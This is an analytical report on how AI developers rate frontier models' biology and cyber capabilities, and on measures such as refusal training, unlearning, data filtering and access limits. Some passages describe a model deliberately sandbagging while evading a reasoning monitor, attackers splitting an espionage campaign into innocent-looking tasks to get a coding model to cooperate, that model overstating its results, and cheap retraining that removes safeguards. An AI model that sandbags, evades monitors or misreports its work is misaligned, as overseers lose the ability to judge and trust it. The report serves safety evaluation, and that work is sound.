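A bottleneck test is better for ruling out a level than for establishing that a model has reached it. If novices can't make a weapon without expert help in the laboratory, a model that can't provide that help doesn't reach the level, however well it answers other biology questions. Even with a model that can provide that help, a novice may be unable to get the materials.

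Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has reached a level. A model that has reached it would pass the test 95% of the time. A model that hasn't would still pass 60% of the time, because the test covers only one of the skills an attacker needs.

| | Chance that the model has reached the level |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% |
| After a pass | 28% |
| After a fail | 3% |

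A fail is informative only if the testers got the model's best performance. If poor prompting meant that a model at the level passed just 70% of the time, a fail would leave a 16% chance that the tested model had reached the level. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound for this reason.

Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model that declines to answer looks like one that doesn't know. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer to get an upper estimate. These are Astra's results on the four tests for the High level in biology:

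| Test | Cut-off | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passes three tests with the adjustment and two without it. The difference comes from the hands-on knowledge test, where Astra refused or only partly answered 16 of the 60 questions. Counting all 16 as correct makes sense for ruling out a level, but it is weak evidence that the model has reached one. Testing a version of Astra without refusal training would give clearer evidence, and OpenAI used such a version in its tests for the Critical level.

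In those tests, the model predicts things like how a change to a protein affects its function. Astra missed the cut-off on all four, so OpenAI kept its biology rating at High. The cut-offs are uncertain. OpenAI set those for the three new tests partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting the cut-offs was difficult.

A low score can also reflect a bad test. On a protein test that OpenAI is now retiring, Astra scored 0%, while its weaker predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.6%. OpenAI also found that a label left in the test environment had revealed the number of correct answers to some trial versions of the model.

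A newer worry is that a model might fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect it if Astra sandbagged without instructions, though the results don't show that Astra does this. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability.

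### Why developers rate up when they can't rule a level out

As models improve, they start to pass the tests that once ruled out a level. The developer then has no good evidence that the model is below that level, but no proof that the model has reached it either. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4. Its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reports uplift trials, expert red-teaming and several biology tests. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help with weapons to need ASL-3 protections, so it released the model with them.

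Rating up makes sense because wrongly leaving out safeguards can cost far more than adding them unnecessarily. Suppose the extra safeguards would cost $20 million in delays and lost sales. If the model has reached the level, releasing it without them would cause an expected $1 billion of harm, and the safeguards would prevent half of that. They are then worth having if there is more than a 4% chance that the model has reached the level (0.04 × $500 million = $20 million), even if the developer thinks it probably hasn't.

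The same label can mean either that a developer found an ability or that it couldn't show the ability was absent. OpenAI's card for Astra lists the model as having reached High in biology, but later explains that OpenAI is treating it as High as a precaution and that laboratory trials could change the conclusion. Developers could easily remove this ambiguity by stating, alongside each level, whether they have demonstrated it or only failed to rule it out.

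According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy puts less emphasis on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Mythos Preview had already reached the top of many concrete tests, so its assessment depended more on judgment.

Developers also need warning before a model reaches a level, so Google sets its alert thresholds lower than its Critical levels. Suppose a model's score rises four points a month, the developer tests it every two months, and the safeguards take three months to build. The alert then has to be at least 20 points below the level, because up to five months could pass between the model crossing the alert and the safeguards being ready. Sudden jumps are harder to plan for. On 22 internal challenges to break into software similar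 to OpenAI's own systems, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded once and Astra ten times.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. The announcement gave no scores. The possibility of a Critical rating was enough for OpenAI to pause any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

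On 18 August, OpenAI described the evidence as "preliminary". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a significant number of Astra and cyber research projects were still on hold. On 1 September, 25 days after its "cannot rule out" rating, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

To be rated Critical, a model must be able to exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or attack hardened targets in new ways when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's first piece of evidence was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. This evidence was weaker than it looked because the flaws were old enough for Astra to have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different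 one that it remembered.

OpenAI then built a similar test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Other tests also showed a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into software similar to OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
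| Working out how programs function without their source code, within four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Irregular's attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

OpenAI doesn't say what score on any of these tests would count as Critical, although it gives cut-offs for its biology tests. The results show that Astra is much better than a model rated High, but Astra could still belong in the High category.

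The strongest evidence came from two long exercises against widely used, well-protected software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, then watched for safety problems and checked the results. They were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a browser and could run its own code outside the browser's sandbox. This copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack, and it succeeded against the public version after another 12 hours. In the other exercise, Astra took less than 12 hours to find previously unknown flaws in an operating system and use one to gain greater control of the machine.

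Irregular's results are more mixed. Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. It also solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. Irregular and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened", or Astra may have had less time or computing power in Irregular's tests.

The remaining judgment is whether Astra could break into "many" hardened systems, since OpenAI doesn't say how many would be enough. Astra's ability to break into such systems is well established, but two successful exercises and a range of weaker targets only suggest that it could break into many of them. That inference is reasonable because the exercises covered two very different kinds of software and the experts gave so little help. Waiting for proof against dozens of systems would also have delayed the safeguards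 that a Critical rating requires.

### Claude Opus 5.5: CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic's rating of Claude Opus 5.5 relied much more on comparison with an earlier model. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 abilities, which concern known weapons, but not CB-2 abilities, which concern new ones. It found only modest differences from Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had also placed below CB-2. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, and Anthropic concluded that these limited the model's ability to replace rare human experts.

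In the earlier tests, Mythos 5.1 fell short on strategic judgment, expert-level original ideas, and technical advice given with the right degree of confidence. These are hard to measure with multiple-choice questions, so Anthropic relied on people who worked with the model and graded its help. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons, so one unusually generous or strict expert could substantially change the result.

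The Frontier Model Forum accepts this kind of comparison if the new model is weaker than one that was safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as one that safeguards made safe and the developer uses similar safeguards again. Anthropic makes the second kind of argument for Opus 5.5, which it released with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Any mistake in the earlier rating carries over to the new one. Small differences can also add up, as in the earlier example of five models that each improved by ten points. Anthropic had already used this approach in July, when its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) described that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, found the approach sensible as long as Anthropic had checked that the new model's lower price and higher speed didn't matter. Price probably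 matters little for CB-2, since the imagined team has millions of dollars, but it would matter more for attackers with little money.

Mowshowitz also noted that Opus 5 looked slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology. A model that is no more capable than another overall can still be better at the one subject that matters for a weapon, so a relative assessment has to compare each dangerous skill separately.

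The wording of the threshold also affects the result. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, explains that CB-2 used to focus on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since May 2026, the model has to be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic considers this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped such a team without replacing anyone might have met the old description and not the new one. Opus 5.5's inability to replace rare experts counts for more under the new wording.

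### A laboratory trial with novices

A trial with people avoids some of this guesswork. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. The main outcome was whether participants completed the core laboratory work, which 5.2% of the AI group did, compared with 6.6% of the other group. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people compared with five.

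The trial could have detected only a large effect because so few people finished, so its result doesn't prove that the models were useless. By a standard rough calculation, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from about 7% to about 22%. It would usually miss an improvement from 7% to 12%, which could matter a great deal if thousands of people had access to the model.

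Hong and colleagues also estimated the effect on a typical individual task. Participants with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed as those without it, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have had any effect from reducing success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. This uncertainty grows when an attack requires several tasks. If it required three and the model had the same effect on each, the chance of completing all three would be about 2.7 times as high with AI (1.4³). The interval for that figure would run from 0.4 to about 18, provided the chance of success without AI was low enough to allow such an increase.

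The trial is good evidence that a model with high scores on biology questions doesn't necessarily make novices competent in the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about Astra or Opus 5.5, because newer models can work through longer tasks and people have had more practice using them. But newer models still can't do the physical work, so their progress on written tests may also overstate how much they have improved as laboratory advisers. No comparable published trial appears to have tested a 2026 model. Until one does, this trial gives reason to doubt that a High rating in biology means novices can already make weapons, but it doesn't justify lowering the rating.

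### What recorded misuse adds

Recorded cases of misuse can show whether attackers will use a model, which tests can't. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its coding tool Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers got the model to cooperate by presenting the operation as legitimate security work and dividing it into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. A small number of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

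Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks by users, so the Claude models of the time had no cyber rating that this attack could contradict. Some had ASL-3 protections, but those were for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI first treated one of its own models as High in cyber in February 2026, several months after a state-backed group was already automating much of its work with AI. The campaign resembles the automated attacks in OpenAI's description of High, although people still made the main decisions.

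The case provides evidence that a benchmark can't, including a real attacker, a rough number of targets and some idea of how often the attacks worked. It doesn't show how many attacks would have succeeded without Claude. A state-backed group has skilled staff and other tools, so the uplift from Claude could have been mainly in speed and scale.

Other reports from the developers fit that reading. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up their existing methods. Both reports predate the models discussed above, so they are poor evidence of what attackers could do with Astra. Each company also chooses which cases to publish.

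Recorded misuse is much less helpful for biological weapons. If serious attempts happen once every 20 years on average, the chance of seeing none in two years is about 90%. If AI doubled that rate, the chance would still be about 82%, so a developer could learn almost nothing from two years without one.

Past cases are more useful for testing safeguards. When OpenAI checks whether its monitoring systems can spot dangerous requests, it includes conversations its investigators found. These conversations help keep the tests realistic, but they can't cover methods nobody has caught yet.

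### Who decides and who checks

OpenAI staff wrote an internal report on Astra's safeguards, which OpenAI keeps private because it includes details that could help attackers. The company's Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders, who also run the business that sells the model, made the final decision that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

OpenAI got some of its evidence from outside testers. Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability, and SecureBio tested its capabilities in biology. OpenAI also shared its threat scenarios for the High level with a few trusted outsiders, but it hasn't published them because they could give attackers ideas. Most readers therefore can't check whether the tests cover the most important steps in those scenarios.

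Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the model's external evaluators. In the summary of the system card, Anthropic reports that outside tests supported its conclusion about the model's AI research abilities. The summary doesn't mention an outside check of the CB-2 finding. Such a check would be especially useful because that finding depends so much on expert opinion.

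Outside testers usually depend on the developer for access, time and information. They can find that a model is more capable than the developer thought, as long as the developer gives them a version without the usual refusals. But testing a model doesn't give them a say in its rating, and neither Irregular nor SecureBio could have stopped Astra's release.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, looked for written commitments to better checks in the frameworks of twelve developers. In this review, mentioned in the previous section, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The results for the four main areas are:

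| Area | Median developer | Best score any developer achieved on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks, including threat modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, including audits and oversight | 20% | 75% |

Threat modelling counts towards the first area, which has the lowest median. This is a serious weakness because a developer that has missed a plausible route to an attack won't test the model for the skills that attack requires. Every developer also scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, a panel can agree on a model's abilities and still have no agreed rule for whether to release it.

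The biggest gap between the median and the best practice is in governance. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a role similar to a chief risk officer. Stelling and colleagues also found that it often wasn't clear who made the final decision or who could veto it. These gaps are easier to fix than those in the science of testing, since banks and airlines have had such roles for decades.

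The review scored what companies had written down, so a developer could get too little credit for using outside testers without promising to, or too much for making a good promise it doesn't keep.

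## Can a developer lower the threat by changing what the model can do?

A developer that wants a lower rating for a model can either remove the dangerous ability, so that the model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, or withhold it, so that the model could help but refuses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls removal "capability limitation" and treats withholding as a separate kind of safeguard.

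Users can't easily tell whether a model lacks an ability or is blocked from using it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic blocked from answering certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's chatbot passes those questions to a different model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still has the abilities that the headline suggests it lacks. Anthropic released the same model, with some of the safeguards removed, as Mythos 5.

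Removing an ability from a model should lower its capability rating, while withholding the ability should lower only the residual rating, which takes safeguards into account. Researchers test which of the two a developer has achieved by training the model further or giving it the missing information, then checking whether the ability comes back.

### Refusal training leaves the ability in place

In refusal training, a developer trains a finished model on many dangerous requests paired with refusals, so that it learns to refuse such requests. The developer may also have people compare pairs of answers, then reward the model for giving the kind they prefer. The Frontier Model Forum says these methods change the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities.

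OpenAI measured how much ability the model's refusals were hiding before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough to train such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to almost 0% while it kept its other abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

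The released model scored zero on a biology test that asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological threat, because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and the use of a browser, so the model either had the knowledge already or could look it up. The trained model stayed below the expert baseline of 54% at spotting errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill.

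The retrained model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about as well on tests run with SecureBio. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach High in biology or cyber even after the retraining.

That is a sensible way to rate an open model, because the result doesn't depend on refusals that anyone with the weights can train away. But the result is weak evidence about newer models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

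### Unlearning weakens the ability

Unlearning also starts from a finished model, but it targets what the model knows. One widely used method, RMU, alters the model so that text about the dangerous subject produces internal patterns close to random noise, while harmless text produces the same patterns as before. A related method, circuit breaking, shifts the internal patterns that dangerous text produces away from their original form.

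A model treated this way can look ignorant. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), circuit breaking lowered scores on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology slightly more than filtering the training data did. But the effect doesn't last under further training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which a few hundred steps brought lost abilities back at negligible cost.

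Further training can remove the protection even when it isn't hostile. O'Brien and colleagues trained their circuit-broken models on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biological weapons, and the protection quickly stopped working. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore undo the unlearning without meaning to.

Unlearning probably leaves the knowledge in the model and only removes the usual way of reaching it. A rater should therefore ignore unlearning in an open model, which users can retrain. Unlearning deserves more weight if users can't retrain the model, but testers would still have to try hard to draw the knowledge out with prompts before lowering the rating.

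### Filtering the training data

Before training, a developer can also use software to find and delete dangerous documents from the training data, such as those about weaponising a pathogen. The model then won't learn their contents unless it can work them out from the remaining documents.

*Deep Ignorance* is the best-known test of this. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Their strictest filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, which removed about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version used a second program to restore harmless documents in part of the data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

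The team tested the models on public questions about fairly harmless biology that is related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so the team removed those that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance in a second format that never showed them the options side by side. Their performance in unrelated subjects did not measurably decline.

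Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and retrained a medium-sized model. Its accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with chance at 25%. The paper calls this a 33% reduction, which is correct as a share of the original 8.7 points above chance (2.9 ÷ 8.7). But the model scored so close to chance before filtering that it had little dangerous knowledge to lose, so the result doesn't show how filtering would affect a model that could help someone build such a weapon.

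They also found that the classifier that was best at recognising dangerous documents in an artificial test set made filtering slightly worse when they added it as a second check on real data. A developer that reports only how accurately its filter sorts documents therefore hasn't shown that filtering reduced the model's dangerous knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, deleted individual tokens instead of whole documents, so an article about farming could stay in the training data without its sentence on food poisoning. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Deleting whole documents lowered performance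 only to that of a model trained with about 1/30 of the computing. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

Filtering and refusals can also work together. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as the unfiltered one, despite lacking medical knowledge. Their document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

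### Whether the ability comes back

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of biology text. The models resisted this more than ten times longer than models protected by unlearning methods. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data, and the team concedes that this is not much training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable data could now undo the filtering for less than $100.

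Suitable data may be the more expensive part. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their biology text came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That text was chosen to be fairly harmless, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how good the data would have to be.

Rathi and Radford compared how much retraining each kind of protection could withstand in their largest models:

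| Protection | Retraining needed to undo it, compared with unlearning |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1 |
| Deleting whole documents | 1.5 times |
| Letting the model read medical tokens but not learn to predict them | 3 times |
| Deleting medical tokens | 13 times |

Document filtering looks much weaker in Rathi and Radford's paper than in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*. The two teams used different unlearning methods and measured recovery differently. O'Brien's team also chose to delete too much rather than too little, while Rathi and Radford balanced the two kinds of mistake. So a developer that says only that it "filtered the data" tells outsiders very little about how durable the result is.

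Maiwald and colleagues, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the test on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and can predict the effects of mutations. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data without viral proteins. This made the largest model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins clearly worse (the average correlation with laboratory measurements fell by 0.124), while its predictions for other proteins hardly changed.

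The effect was uneven across virus families, which the average doesn't show. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the loss. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018, so the filter did almost nothing to address concerns about influenza.

Retraining on the missing proteins then restored the largest model's performance for $47 to $79 of computing. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so collecting the data is no obstacle. Training only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins also closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the original unfiltered one, although an unfiltered model given the same training stayed ahead. However, the models got good at a viral family only after training on it, so controls on a few sensitive datasets might still work.

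The newest approach filters text out of the main training data and also trains the model to become worse at predicting that text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this with medical text, placing the extra training between ordinary training steps. Undoing both measures in a model with 1 billion parameters took more than 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $100 estimate for *Deep Ignorance*, the attack would still cost only about $2,000. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a related method, adding documents full of false biology to the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often increased the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

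An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models each one with a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because filtering had removed the facts but not their ability to use information in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than a model with only one. No combination of protections withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied passages.

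O'Brien and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, since a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves. That is true for a biologist, but a novice may not understand the passage, and a model that explains it and answers follow-up questions gives them real help. So a tester should let a filtered model search the web before deciding that it falls below a level written for novices, such as OpenAI's High or Anthropic's CB-1.

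OpenAI also filtered gpt-oss's training data, with less apparent effect. It removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut, and the two did about equally well in biology. Halving a dataset probably removes few facts completely, because most facts appear in more than one document. Wallace and colleagues suggest that adding biology data back might not quickly help attackers either, but they didn't test this.

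Filtering therefore justifies a lower capability rating for a model that stays on the developer's servers, provided that the model still fails when testers supply documents. The case for a lower rating is much weaker if the weights are open. A trained group could easily pay for the retraining, so the rating for such a group should hardly change. A novice probably couldn't do the retraining, but could download a model that somebody else had retrained.

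### What removal costs defenders

Dangerous biology can be at least partly separated from useful biology. The facts that matter most for a weapon appear in a small share of documents, and most people who ask a chatbot about biology never need them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this concentration is why filtering works on scientific knowledge but not on traits such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

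Developers can't cleanly separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slightly reduced their models' scores in biology, the neighbouring subject they were trying to protect. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the knowledge a model needs to help with vaccines could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen, and that dangerous abilities can emerge from combinations of harmless-looking data. General biology tests would miss much of the loss in usefulness, because it affects the few scientists who work on the deleted topics.

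A developer could give those scientists the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database that only trusted users can search, which would take advantage of the model's ability to use documents it is given. Maiwald and colleagues describe training a model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in a small part of the network, then deleting that part from the public version, so that one training run produces both a full model and a public one. Both methods require the developer to decide whom to trust with access.

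Harmful skills are much harder to separate from useful ones in cybersecurity. A defender has to find a flaw before fixing it, just as an attacker has to find it before exploiting it, and often has to show that it can be exploited before anyone will treat it as urgent. Hacking skill also seems to be mostly general competence. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises, it hardly improved. It usually failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches, faults that would also make it a poor programmer. If hacking does depend mostly on general competence, removing it would probably also make the model worse at ordinary software work.

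Anthropic has partially tried this. ITPro quotes the company as saying that, while training Claude Opus 4.7, it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model better than Opus 4.6 overall but about the same in cyber, which is consistent with a modest success. It could also have happened by chance, since models don't improve equally in everything. Only a comparison with a version trained without the experiment would show whether the experiment made the difference.

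In an invented example, a widely used program has 100 serious flaws. Without AI, its maintainers fix 10 of them, and attackers then find 9 of the remaining 90. With a capable model, the maintainers fix 60, and attackers who have the model find 20 of the remaining 40.

| Who has a capable model | Flaws fixed | Flaws attackers find |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Both sides | 60 | 20 of 40 |
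| Attackers only | 10 | 45 of 90 |
| Maintainers only | 60 | 4 of 40 |

If this is the only capable model in the world, removing the ability helps, because attackers find 9 flaws instead of 20. If attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere and the maintainers can't, removing it raises the number attackers find from 20 to 45. The best outcome by far is for only the maintainers to have the model, which removing the ability can't achieve.

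### The threat from one model and the threat overall

Removing a capability lowers the threat from that model if the removal lasts, but whether it lowers the overall threat depends on what else attackers can use. In the earlier example of ten would-be attackers a year, completely removing the model's ability to write a workable plan leaves only the one person who could write one unaided, so successful attacks fall from 0.5 a year to 0.05.

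The reduction in threat lasts until somebody releases a comparable model that still has the ability. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to be six to twelve months behind closed ones. In the example, a six-month delay would prevent about 0.23 successful attacks, and a one-year delay would prevent 0.45. The benefit would be smaller if some of the ten waited, and could be larger if hospitals and laboratories used the time to prepare. The Frontier Model Forum says that safeguards in general may become obsolete once other developers train similar models without them.

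Removing knowledge from a model sometimes wouldn't delay attackers, because they could get the same help from another model. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that on most of their biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Removing more biology knowledge from gpt-oss would therefore have done little to stop anyone. The comparison may have understated what the other models could do, because the researchers didn't give them the extra training they gave gpt-oss.

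This reasoning is correct for each release but leads to a bad result if every developer relies on it. Nobody removes a dangerous ability, because another developer's model is always nearly as good, and the best available model keeps improving. Small steps add up, as they did in the earlier example of five models. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging each open release by its absolute risk as well as by what it adds. By that standard, a developer can have good reason to remove a dangerous ability that other models still have, particularly in biology, where removal does fairly little harm to everyone else and competitors might follow.

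## Can a developer lower the threat by changing who has access?

Restricting access to a model can lower the threat because fewer would-be attackers can use it. The model's capability level, such as High or CB-1, should stay the same because its abilities haven't changed.

### Five forms of access

A developer can keep a model inside the company, give a few testers access, open it to approved professions, offer it to the public with safeguards, or publish its weights. The last column of the table continues the invented example in which ten people a year want to carry out an attack and only one can plan it unaided. In this example, one of the other nine works for an approved organisation, and the publicly available model with safeguards refuses to help seven of the nine.

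| Form of access | Who can reach the full abilities | Can the developer reverse it? | People with a workable plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and some contractors | Yes | 1 a year |
| A few vetted testers | Staff and the testers | Yes, except for what the testers have learned | 1 a year |
| Approved professions | Everyone in the programme, and anyone who takes over one of their accounts | Yes, with the same exception | 2 a year |
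| Public service with safeguards | Staff, and users who get past the safeguards | Partly, because users keep the answers they already have | 3 a year |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers | No | 10 a year |

If each plan has a 5% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks ranges from 0.05 to 0.5 a year, although the model is the same in every row.

Anthropic's "Model 2" is an example of a model kept for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos, the company's most capable line. Anthropic may not be withholding it because of danger. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), suggests that it may be specialised for the company's own work, or that Anthropic may worry about speeding up its competitors.

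Google may skip its full capability assessment for a release to a small number of trusted testers if its reviewers would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a Critical level. This is reasonable if the testers really are few and trustworthy, since the limit on access then provides most of the protection against misuse.

Ending access only stops future use. The effects of offering a model to the public are especially hard to reverse because a competitor can collect the model's answers and train another model on them, which researchers call distillation. The copy may have some of the original's dangerous abilities and none of its safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they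 clearly improve the copy at high-risk tasks. Anthropic shortens and rewords some of the reasoning that users see to make it less useful for training, but says these defences are not yet highly robust.

### Fable and Mythos

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the clearest case of one model with two kinds of access. They have identical weights, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains, but Fable's classifiers block a wider range of requests. Anthropic offers Fable to the general public and Mythos by invitation through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. Tests before release had shown a large advance in hacking ability, so Anthropic withheld the model from the public until Fable's safeguards were ready.

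Fable's safeguards cover cybersecurity and biology. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Fable entirely rejects dual-use biology questions, whose answers could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* illustrates why being more selective is so hard with the example of captopril, a common blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. One misuse case that Leong describes involved the automated design of toxic venom peptides. A classifier that sees only a question about venom can't distinguish between the two kinds of project, and a skilled attacker will make the question look like ordinary research.

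| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The general public | Those invited through Project Glasswing |
| Classifiers | Broad | Narrower |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | CB-1 | CB-1 |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Below CB-2 | Below CB-2 |
| Cyberattacks by users | No threshold | No threshold |

The ratings are the same because they describe the model the two share. In its June 2026 system card for the pair, Anthropic says the CB-2 finding is much less clear than it was for earlier models. It also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

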